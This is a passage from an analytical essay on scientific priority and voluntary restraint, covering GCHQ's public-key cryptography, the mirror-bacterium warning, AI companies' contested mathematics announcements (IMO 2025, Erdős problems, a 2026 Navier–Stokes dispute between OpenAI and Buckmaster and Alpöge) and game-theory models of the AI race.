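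The awards are defensible. The Americans reached the discoveries independently and published them. They also developed digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and which the British had not described. As with Newton and Leibniz, the credit went to those who disclosed their work. GCHQ's secrecy was not restraint in the usual sense, because the mathematicians had no say in it and the agency was not trying to make the invention safer. But the case shows that discoverers who keep quiet for decades can lose credit to others who are free to publish. It also fits the argument from replaceability, because others matched Williamson in only about two years and Cocks in less than four.

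### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. Chemists can already make some mirror-image proteins, which are useful in medicine because the body breaks them down slowly. A few biologists had hoped to go further and build a whole bacterium from mirror-image molecules, which would have been one of the most spectacular firsts in biology.

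In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should build a mirror bacterium, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to notice a mirror bacterium or be unable to destroy it. Many of the viruses and microbes that limit ordinary bacteria probably couldn't attack it either. It could live on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form. In the worst case, it could spread through the environment and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants. The argument relies on what biologists know about ordinary bacteria, since nobody has a mirror bacterium to test, and the scientists describe its uncertainties in a detailed report that accompanied the warning.

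Some of the signatories had wanted to make a mirror cell themselves. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had been working towards one and stopped after she studied the risks. Others, such as the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak, had spent years on related questions about how to build a cell. The signatories proposed that researchers not create mirror bacteria, and that funders not pay for such work, unless strong evidence emerged that the bacteria would be safe. They did not object to work on individual mirror-image molecules.

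Discussions continued in 2025 at conferences in Paris and Manchester, and a UNESCO advisory committee recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium. Ting Zhu, a chemist in China who leads one of the most advanced programmes on mirror-image molecules, did not sign the warning. He has argued that a mirror organism is very far off and that restrictions could hold back useful research. His view matters because his laboratory makes some of the components a mirror cell would need.

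In 2026 no mirror bacterium is known to exist, and no treaty specifically forbids making one. The absence of a mirror bacterium is not yet much evidence that the warning in *Science* worked, because its signatories estimated that one was at least ten years away. But a distant goal is probably easier to give up. Only a few groups have the skills, none was about to succeed, and none has a finished result that a rival could publish first. The signatories have also gained some recognition, because the warning was itself a prominent publication.

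### What protected the credit

The table divides the fission and DNA cases in two, because each began with an attempt that not everyone joined.

| Case | What scientists held back | How long | Who took part | Credit | Did a rival get there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia, 1939 | Papers on neutrons from fission | A few weeks | Americans and some British; Paris refused | Shared with Paris | Yes, Paris published first |
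| Breit's committee, 1940–46 | Plutonium and other fission research | Five years for plutonium | American journals, voluntarily; wartime secrecy covered several other countries | Kept | No known rival made plutonium first |
| Berg's laboratory, from 1971 | Putting tumour-virus DNA into bacteria | Two years until others cloned animal DNA | One laboratory | Kept for joining DNA, lost for cloning | Yes, with safer DNA |
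| Moratorium, 1974–75 | Two kinds of DNA experiment | Seven months | Everyone, as far as is known | No known loss | No |
| GCHQ, 1970–97 | Public-key cryptography | 24 years for Cocks's method | GCHQ staff only | Late and partial | Yes, in 1976 and 1977 |
| Mirror life, since 2024 | Building a mirror bacterium | Under two years so far | Signatories and others who agree | Too early to tell | No |

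A dated record could prove who was first, but it was not enough to keep the credit, because colleagues gave most of it to whoever told them about a discovery first. GCHQ had dated reports, and historians accept that its mathematicians came first. But GCHQ had not promised to publish the reports, and by the time it released them, the methods had carried other people's names for twenty years. The plutonium discoverers also had dated papers, and they kept the credit. An independent journal held their papers, Breit's committee had promised to publish them, and nobody else published the same discovery in the meantime.

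Whether a rival made a discovery first depended most on whether competitors had agreed to hold back. Berg lost priority when he paused alone and, as far as anyone knows, lost nothing further when everyone paused together. But the joint pause was also less demanding, since it lasted only seven months and left scientists free to do many other experiments. These cases also don't show that scientists can usually reach such an agreement. The physicists failed to agree in peacetime, when the French could still expect to be first, and succeeded in 1940, as German troops were overrunning France. Once the American bomb project had grown, most of the physicists who could have made a competing discovery were working for it.

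Berg and the mirror-life researchers also benefited from being able to stop after one achievement and before the next. Bergstrom and colleagues showed that scientists may neglect the later stages of a problem if they can earn credit for the early ones. For the same reason, scientists lose less credit by holding back when only the last stage is dangerous. Berg gave up cloning but could still publish his work on joining DNA, and chemists can still publish work on mirror-image molecules. A mathematician at GCHQ, however, could not publish even a harmless part of his discovery.

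Public acknowledgement from a respected colleague can help too. When Niels Bohr brought the news of fission to America in January 1939, he tried to protect the priority of Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch, who had explained it. Stuewer (1985) concludes in *Bringing the News of Fission to America* that he succeeded. But the Nobel Prize for fission went to Otto Hahn alone, which shows that recognized priority doesn't always bring matching prestige, even when nobody disputes the facts.

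Junior scientists usually had the most to lose. Kennedy and Wahl helped discover plutonium but did not share the Nobel Prize. Berg's reputation survived his decision to stop, while Mertz gave up the result that could have established hers. Szilard had foreseen this problem. After younger physicists at Columbia objected, he wrote to the head of the government's uranium committee that someone who had "not yet made a name for himself" should not have to withhold his work without compensation. He suggested a special fund to supplement such a person's salary, but the committee did not act on it.

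## How do AI companies compete to be first?

Most of the scientists who held back had rivals of about their own size. A university mathematician may now be competing with a frontier lab that can run thousands of copies of a program on her problem. AI companies also compete for benchmark records and early product launches, but their races in mathematics are the easiest to follow because the problems are famous, other people can check the answers, and the competitors have published dated accounts of their work. The two disputes that left the most evidence were over a school competition in 2025 and the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026.

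### The 2025 olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school students try to solve six problems, worth seven points each, over two sessions of four and a half hours. It attracted AI developers because the problems are new every year and require full proofs. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal, so the first gold became an obvious next milestone.

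Students needed 35 of the 42 points for gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Several AI companies, but not OpenAI, had arranged for the contest's official markers to mark their systems' answers. On 19 July, shortly after the closing ceremony, OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced on X that an experimental model had solved five of the problems and scored 35, under the students' time limits and without tools or the internet. OpenAI had asked three former medallists to mark the proofs, which it also posted online. On 21 July Google DeepMind announced that a version of its Gemini model had also scored 35, and that the official markers had marked its work.

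People involved gave different accounts of what the organisers had asked. Joseph Myers, a coordinator, wrote in an online forum that the jury and coordinators generally found it "rude and inappropriate" to announce AI results so soon, when attention should be on the students. Harmonic, a start-up that took part, said the IMO's board had given it a date for announcing its results. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Noam Brown of OpenAI each gave another version on X.

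| Who described the request | What the organisers wanted | Whom they asked | When the company announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Myers, IMO coordinator | A wait of at least a week after the closing ceremony | AI developers in general | – |
| Harmonic | No results before 28 July | Companies that took part | 28 July |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | A wait until experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim | All AI labs | 21 July, with permission |
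| Noam Brown, OpenAI | A wait until the closing ceremony was over | OpenAI, in one conversation | 19 July |

All four accounts could be true. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, told Reuters that the companies working with the organisers were allowed to publish from 21 July, so the board seems to have relaxed its original date after OpenAI's announcement. Brown said the IMO had invited OpenAI two months earlier to a version of the contest in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. OpenAI declined because it was working on proofs in ordinary language, and according to Brown nobody offered it a version that used them. OpenAI had therefore promised nothing, and it honoured the one request Brown says it received. None of the accounts shows whether OpenAI knew that its competitors had agreed to wait longer.

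Thang Luong of Google DeepMind objected that nobody could claim a medal without using the official marking scheme, since losing one point would have given OpenAI silver instead of gold. The objection was fair because OpenAI's score was exactly on the boundary, although no serious error in its proofs is known. The organisers added that they could not verify how much computing any company had used or whether people had helped, and this limitation also applied to Google DeepMind.

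OpenAI was the only company claiming a gold for two days, and then Google DeepMind had the first official gold. Reuters reported Google's result as a gold and OpenAI's as a claim. Nobody has measured how those two days affected OpenAI's standing. The students, who had no part in the companies' competition, lost some attention either way.

### Ten problems that already had solutions

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president of OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On the site, "open" meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed.

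Weil deleted the post. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also publicised the results, explained that the model had only searched the literature, and argued, reasonably, that this was valuable too. But finding existing solutions did not make OpenAI the first to solve the problems. The mistake may have come from haste or misunderstanding, and a message to Bloom before the announcement would have prevented it.

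### A rumour about Navier–Stokes

For a moving fluid that nobody can compress, the Navier–Stokes equations are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f, with ∇·u = 0

where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (internal friction), and f any outside force, such as stirring. Mathematicians want to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can "blow up", meaning that the speed somewhere grows without limit in a finite time.

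Charles Fefferman of Princeton University wrote the Clay Mathematics Institute's official description of the problem, which offers four routes to the million-dollar prize. Routes A and B require a proof that smooth flows always stay smooth when there is no outside force. Routes C and D require an example that breaks down, and they allow a smooth outside force. (A and C concern endless space, while B and D concern a space that repeats like wallpaper.)

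Allowing a force makes the equations easy to satisfy, since one can choose f to fit almost any flow. But as a flow blows up, the other terms grow without limit, and f normally grows with them. To meet the Clay conditions, the growing terms must cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved one of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, had come close. They combined an infinite sequence of flows, none of which blew up by itself, into one that did, but the combined force was not smooth.

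Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, spent about a year trying to make the force smooth. They worked in their own names rather than for their employers, and used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's programming assistant, Codex. They began with simpler equations for fluids in porous materials such as sand. For that paper, *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* (2026), Claude identified the key elements of the Spanish proof, and Buckmaster and Alpöge then simplified the argument with many ideas of their own. In August 2026 they succeeded with the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. They wanted several weeks to make the proofs readable.

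| Date (2026) | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Obtain a blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth force | |
| 22 August | Verify it in Lean | |
| 28 August | | Starts training a new internal model |
| 1 September | | Hears a rumour and starts work on the Millennium problems |
| 3 September | Buckmaster emails an OpenAI mathematician about the rumours | The mathematician asks for details and offers computing power |
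| 5 September | | Its agents finish a Navier–Stokes proof |
| 6 September | Buckmaster speaks to OpenAI twice and rejects its proposals | Finishes the Lean verification and tells Buckmaster about its result |
| 7 September | Publish three results, just before midnight | |
| 8 September | | Publishes its proof |

OpenAI's researchers decided to try their new model on all the open Millennium problems after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of them, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). "We were curious if ours could do it too," OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. The pair the rumour was about had solved neither problem. Their closest result was an unverified proof for a version of Navier–Stokes with weaker friction.

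### Eighty-eight hours

OpenAI used agents, which are copies of the model that exchange messages and work without step-by-step instructions. It gave the four versions of the Navier–Stokes problem to separate groups of agents, and also assigned some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to find a blow-up for the Euler equations with no outside force, which is a stronger result than Buckmaster and Alpöge's.

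The researchers then concentrated on Navier–Stokes. They moved agents over from other Millennium problems, showed them the Euler solution, and used Codex to collect useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. Partway through, they switched to a further-trained version of the model. On 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of about 10,000 agents produced a proof by routes C and D. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify a version in Lean.

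The agents wrote 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) on all the problems, about 130 billion of them on Navier–Stokes. Bubeck, who led the effort, told Quanta Magazine that the computing cost several million dollars. OpenAI representatives said a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort, according to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reached the same figure by applying the public price of GPT-6 Astra to all 300 billion tokens. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would cost about $6.5 million, which few mathematics departments could spend on one problem in a week.

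### What the two sides dispute

On 6 September OpenAI told Buckmaster about its proof and discussed how to announce it. OpenAI says that it still believed the pair had solved Navier–Stokes, and that it offered a joint announcement that would release both results at the same time and recognise the pair's priority. It learned only during these talks that they had solved the Euler equations instead. Buckmaster describes two proposals, both of which he rejected. Under the first, the pair would post their Euler result and OpenAI would post Navier–Stokes the next day. Under the second, Buckmaster would post the Euler result and then write the Navier–Stokes paper alone, acknowledging that an OpenAI model had found the proof. The two accounts are consistent if OpenAI changed its offer after learning what the pair had proved.

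A joint announcement had worked for Darwin and Wallace, who had the same theory, but here each side had a result the other lacked. Buckmaster also thought OpenAI was about to give a false account of how it had found the proof. He had first heard that OpenAI had simply given the model the problem statement, but learned during the calls that a whole team had tried many approaches.

Buckmaster says that Bubeck twice asked for Alpöge's name to be left off because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Bubeck disputes this, according to *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?* (Washenko, 2026). He says they were discussing whether Buckmaster could be the lead author of a rewritten version of OpenAI's proof, and that he thought it inappropriate for a competitor's employee to be an author of that version. Buckmaster also says that when he threatened to go public, he was asked, "Why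 would you ruin your career?" Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times' *Prof, OpenAI spar as headway made in Millennium Problem*. Outsiders cannot settle what was said, or in what tone, without a recording or another witness's account.

The more important question is whether the pair's unpublished work helped OpenAI. Buckmaster had kept his drafts in Codex, and he found it suspicious that OpenAI had chosen the approach that includes an outside force, which almost nobody else was pursuing. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's, but its Euler proof was completely different.

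The similarity is weak evidence of copying, because both sides could read the papers of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI's agents had a stored copy of the internet, and OpenAI's manuscript cites their work. OpenAI also says that it tried all four versions of the problem. If so, it would have tried the forced ones without any tip. The rumour may still have helped by suggesting that a famous problem was within reach. Researchers who expect success may put more resources into a problem and give up less easily, even if they know nothing about the method.

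OpenAI has firmly denied that anyone read the pair's work. Its research chief, Mark Chen, said no people or AI systems had searched user data, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*. OpenAI was at first less certain about training. On 8 September it wrote that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. It later said an internal investigation had confirmed that Buckmaster's prompts "could not have influenced the system in any way, including through training", according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* also reports this change.

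The later statement answers the question OpenAI had left open, but outsiders have only the company's word for it. The dates do not rule out that the pair's data reached the model, since the pair had their Euler proof almost two weeks before OpenAI began training it. But nobody has published evidence that the data did, and Buckmaster himself wrote that he did not know. An outside auditor with access to the training records could probably find out.

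### Does the proof meet the Clay terms?

If correct, OpenAI's proof answers the problem as Fefferman wrote it, because routes C and D allow a smooth external force. It does not settle whether a fluid can blow up without one, which is the question many specialists had in mind. Scientific American made this distinction soon after the announcement.

The Clay Mathematics Institute wrote in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* on 11 September 2026 that the problem "has apparently been settled" and that its process was "deliberately unhurried". The institute will consider a solution for the prize only after it has been in print for at least two years in a qualifying publication and mathematicians have generally accepted it. The earliest possible date for an award is therefore September 2028, and probably later, because OpenAI first released the proof itself rather than through a journal. OpenAI has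 said it does not intend to claim the prize.

The Clay Mathematics Institute had not made an award by 4 December. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) defends the slow process on the grounds that acceptance depends on human understanding as well as correctness. The rules also cover how to assign credit, which may be difficult here. Fefferman called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. In 2010 Grigori Perelman turned down the only Millennium prize awarded so far, partly because he thought Richard Hamilton's earlier work deserved as much credit as his own.

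### What has been checked and conceded

OpenAI acknowledges that the pair came first on the Euler equations with a force, and claims to have come first on Navier–Stokes. Nobody seems to dispute this, since the pair did not claim a full Navier–Stokes proof in September. Both sides also acknowledge the Spanish work. In its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), the European Mathematical Society praised the achievement and credited Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng with the strategy behind it. The society was troubled that OpenAI had used a model unavailable to other mathematicians.

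The Lean version gives strong evidence that the theorem is true, but not that the paper's argument is correct. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, October 2026) showed that the Lean proof differs from the paper's. In one lemma, the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of another function than appear in the result. The corresponding Lean theorem is weaker because it sums a different series and needs five more. Elsewhere, the Lean code reaches a different bound on the pressure by a different argument. The paper could therefore contain an error that the Lean check would not catch.

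Bastounis and colleagues do not say that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) and its sequel, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026), both cite the manuscript. These citations suggest that mathematicians are interested in it, but they do not verify its 166 pages.

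On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge published a 79-page paper claiming a blow-up with no outside force. This result would settle the question OpenAI's proof left open. But they had not yet released a file of numerical data needed to verify a key step, so nobody outside the team could fully check it.

The same day, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium problem about prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. Two organisations that develop Lean and its library certified the proof a day later. Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note, but not the written argument, which the Associated Press reported is more than 250,000 pages long. In September Buckmaster had insisted that people should first read a mathematical argument rather than a certificate from a computer.

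OpenAI also began to announce results in bulk. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts by the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof, according to *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many included Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. This was much more careful than the claim about Erdős's problems a year earlier. But anyone already working on one of the problems the manuscripts addressed could lose priority that day, without having heard even a rumour beforehand. At a meeting in London later that month, mathematicians complained that AI companies were publishing papers almost nobody could understand.

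OpenAI handled its next Millennium claim differently. On 26 October it announced that a model had solved half of a problem about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe forces inside atoms. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while five outside physicists assessed it. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they declared themselves satisfied on 10 November and published the Lean code, but did not claim to fully understand the written proof. The early announcement still let OpenAI claim priority two weeks before anyone outside the company had confirmed the result.

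### When a rumour starts a race

Rivals in earlier races usually needed months to catch up, because they had to learn a method, hire people or grow crystals. OpenAI had a Navier–Stokes proof four days after hearing a rumour. After about a year of work, Buckmaster and Alpöge had a lead of more than two weeks on the forced Euler equations. They kept priority for that result but lost the chance to use their lead on the larger Navier–Stokes problem. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote on 7 September that they were close enough that finishing looked feasible, though nobody can know whether or when they would have succeeded.

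Secrecy matters more when a rival is fast. Suppose a team needs 28 days to write up a finished proof, and there is a 3 percent chance each day that news of it will leak. If a rival needs a year to catch up, the team has little to lose by talking. But a rival who needs only four days, and always succeeds, can win if the news leaks in the first 24 days, and the chance of that is 52 percent. If the team is more secretive and reduces the daily chance of a leak to 1 percent, its risk falls to 21 percent. These figures are invented, and real rivals often fail.

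*OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem*, an article in Timothy B. Lee's newsletter Understanding AI, makes a similar argument without numbers. Its point is that mathematicians would have to hide unpublished results from one another if OpenAI's conduct became normal. According to the article, it is bad form in mathematics to hear of someone's promising early results and rush to finish first. That norm is widely shared, though mathematicians have broken it before. OpenAI could answer that it thought it was competing with Anthropic, another large company, and that it offered to share the announcement when it contacted the pair.

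No one has yet measured whether mathematicians have become more secretive, but some have published more hastily. Buckmaster and Alpöge released their papers weeks earlier than they wanted, and Buckmaster apologised that the Euler paper "can only be described as AI slop". Hill and Stein found the same loss of quality among structural biologists who feared being scooped. Bergstrom and colleagues' model also suggests that a small team with strong rivals should publish each stage as soon as it is finished.

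OpenAI's own account is good evidence that a rumour started this effort, since the admission does not flatter the company. The evidence that money alone can erase a small team's lead is weaker, because OpenAI had just acquired a much better model and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already published most of the strategy. The same effort covered the other open Millennium problems, but OpenAI announced no solution to any of them in September. This was not a fair test, because OpenAI had moved agents away from those problems, but it suggests that rumours are most dangerous to teams when a rival is already able to complete their remaining steps.

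Mathematicians also depend on tools made by the AI companies they compete with. Buckmaster paid OpenAI out of his research funds while OpenAI could outspend him on a closely related problem. According to Axios, OpenAI does not by default train on what enterprise customers enter, and people with personal accounts can opt out. These settings protect a draft only if the company follows them, and they do not prevent rumours about the work. A mathematician who avoids the tools keeps her drafts private but works more slowly than rivals who use them, so someone else is more likely to finish first.

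## How much of the AI race is about prestige rather than money or security?

OpenAI spent several million dollars on the Navier–Stokes problem and does not intend to claim the Clay prize. It seems to have been paying for prestige, but the result also advertised its models to customers and investors. Much of what AI companies do could similarly have more than one motive. Four motives could explain why they race: recognition, profit, national security, and the belief that the world will be safer if their own company wins.

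The table sets out what companies and researchers would do if only one of these motives mattered.

| Only motive | Announcing results | Feats without a product | Choosing a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Announce every first as early as possible | Pay for them readily | Accept lower pay to publish |
| Profit | Announce what attracts customers or investors, hide the method | Pay for them only as advertising or as a step towards products | Go where the pay is highest |
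| National security | Hide whatever an enemy could copy | Pay for them only if they have military uses | Accept secrecy |
| Belief that one's own lab is the safest winner | Hide dangerous methods, share safety research with rivals | Avoid them if they would speed up rivals | Join the most trusted lab, even for less money |

Prestige, money and security can lead to the same behavior. A company that wants only profit will still announce that it was first if doing so brings in customers, and a state may show off a weapon to deter an enemy. The best tests are therefore choices in which a person or company has to give up one of the three to get another.

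### Pay and the freedom to publish

Some biologists have accepted lower pay in return for the freedom to publish. For *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern collected job offers that postdoctoral biologists had received. Some firms encouraged their scientists to publish, while others considered it a waste of time. Stern compared different offers to the same person, because the ablest scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom, which would make a comparison of average salaries misleading. He found that firms that gave scientists more freedom offered lower salaries. In a 1999 working paper, he estimated the difference at about 25 percent on average.

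The biologists may have valued publishing even more than that, because firms also benefit when their scientists publish and may pass on some of this benefit as higher pay. Firms benefit because scientists who publish hear about other people's discoveries sooner. But prestige is only one reason to want to publish. Papers also help a scientist return to a university, and firms that allow publishing often let scientists choose their own projects.

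AI researchers have recently moved toward higher pay and away from open publication. Dinlersoz and Goldschlag (2026) and their co-authors used publication and employment records to track 42,000 of them over two decades. The top 1 percent of publishing scientists in industry now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, a gap that has grown fivefold since 2001. Researchers who move to industry publish less and patent more, which the Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* describes as a shift from open science to proprietary innovation. *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future of Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) cites a reported offer of $250 million from Meta to one researcher.

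This looks like the profit motive, but companies also offer computing power that universities cannot match, and a researcher can now become famous for work on a well-known model without publishing the method. Measuring what AI researchers would pay for recognition would require repeating Stern's comparison using offers from AI companies with different publishing rules, which nobody appears to have done.

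Surveys are weak evidence of what motivates people who work on AI. The news outlet Semafor and the AI company G42 asked 750 American AI professionals what they wanted from a job, and reported that pay mattered less than cutting-edge projects and the freedom to experiment. But few of the respondents are likely to work at frontier labs, and people can easily say that money isn't their main concern, whether or not it's true.

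### What researchers and founders have said

In 2015 the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked Geoffrey Hinton why he kept working on AI if he expected governments to misuse it. According to *The New Yorker*, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet". The physicist Robert Oppenheimer used the same word in 1954, when he said that scientists who see something "technically sweet" go ahead and do it.

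Hinton's answer is believable because it does not flatter him. But he was describing the pleasure of discovery, which is different from wanting credit. A scientist who is only curious would be happy to read a rival's solution, or to find one and tell nobody. In 2023, after leaving Google, Hinton told *The New York Times* that he consoled himself with the normal excuse that somebody else would have done the work if he had not.

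The founders of AI companies have more often said that they want the right people to win. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public years later in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Because Altman wrote it privately, it is better evidence than a press release, but he was writing to a possible funder who distrusted Google.

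A company that sincerely believes it is the safest has a reason to race as hard as one that wants glory, so its speed is weak evidence of its motive. The two motives would lead to different behavior if a safer rival pulled ahead. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to being the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. No frontier lab is known to have stopped racing in order to help a rival. The companies may still be sincere, because each can believe that no rival is both safer and close enough to AGI.

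### Money and national security

Recognition cannot explain the scale of the race. Sanders and Schneier report that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent $380 billion on AI in 2025, vastly more than the Navier–Stokes effort cost. Investors supply such sums because they expect a return. In November 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI expected its annual revenue to reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. Reuters had reported in October that OpenAI was preparing for a stock market listing that could value it at $1 trillion, and in December the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had hired lawyers to prepare for its own listing.

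Prestige helps a company raise money and hire, so even a company that cared only about profit would seek some prestige. This makes it hard to tell how much of the race is about prestige rather than profit.

Governments mostly talk about rivalry between countries. The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, subtitled "Winning the Race", says that the United States is competing for global dominance in AI. The plan appeals to money, security and national prestige together, promising the winner economic and military benefits and comparing the contest to the space race. China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to lead the world in AI by 2030.

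Many commentators accept the security argument. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects essays on topics including whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance between the United States and China. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online post by a philosophy teacher, quotes former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 called hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful".

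Security concerns only partly explain what governments and companies do. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, which fits a security motive. But in December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell one of its more powerful chips there in return for a quarter of the revenue. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have published the weights of capable models, which Americans can download too. That makes little sense if the main aim is to keep an advantage from an enemy, and more if the aim is to win users and admiration. Companies that want to avoid regulation also have a reason to warn about China, whether or not they believe it is a threat.

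### What the winner gets in models of the race

Several researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to study races between AI developers. In their models, the prize for winning is mainly commercial, or strategic if the players are states. Prestige can affect these models only by making the prize larger, and no known study has measured its share of the prize.

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013, published in a journal in 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman proposed the model that most later ones build on. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works safely with probability s, and otherwise there is a disaster.

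A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e to it on average. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. It stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

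(s × e)/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(e × n)

If this is more than 1, every team is completely safe. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas to races with µ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
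|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

These races become more dangerous with more teams, more enmity between them and, more surprisingly, more knowledge of each other's capabilities. If everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts safety only enough to discourage the team in second place. It chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the level of enmity, so a leader with a close rival takes large risks. When nobody knows who is ahead, no team has this particular reason to cut corners.

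In the model, a desire to be first would appear as enmity, because a team that wants the credit loses something when a rival succeeds, even if the rival's AI is safe and useful to everyone. But a company that would lose its customers, or a country that fears its neighbour, would have the same enmity, so the model can't be used to distinguish prestige from money or security.

### Racing for something not worth winning

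Firms can also end up racing when all of them would prefer not to. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, as the number of firms grows, the industry moves resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Past a critical number, firms still race although achieving AGI has a negative expected value even for the winner.

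Dziuda explained why to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026). A catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well join and hope to win. Suppose a safe AGI is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to anyone else, a catastrophe is worth −100 to every firm, and the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent. A firm without rivals could then expect 8 − 20, or −12, from building AGI, so it would not build it. But if a rival will build it regardless, a firm can expect −20 if it stays out and 4 − 20, or −16, if it joins and has an even chance of winning.

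These figures are invented, and they assume that joining the race does not make a catastrophe more likely. If the second firm's entry raised the chance of catastrophe to 24 percent, the firm would do slightly better by staying out. A firm therefore has the most reason to race at a loss when it thinks that joining adds little to the danger.

Tan's *The Suicide Region* applies a similar idea to the United States and China, which in its model may race even though the risk makes the race a bad bet. These results could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about catastrophe and ask for regulation but keep building. These executives would also behave this way if they wanted to be first and only said they were worried, so their behaviour does not confirm the models.

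In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer. But when there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because a firm that still expects to gain from AGI spends some of the extra resources on protecting that gain.

### How much the contest speeds things up

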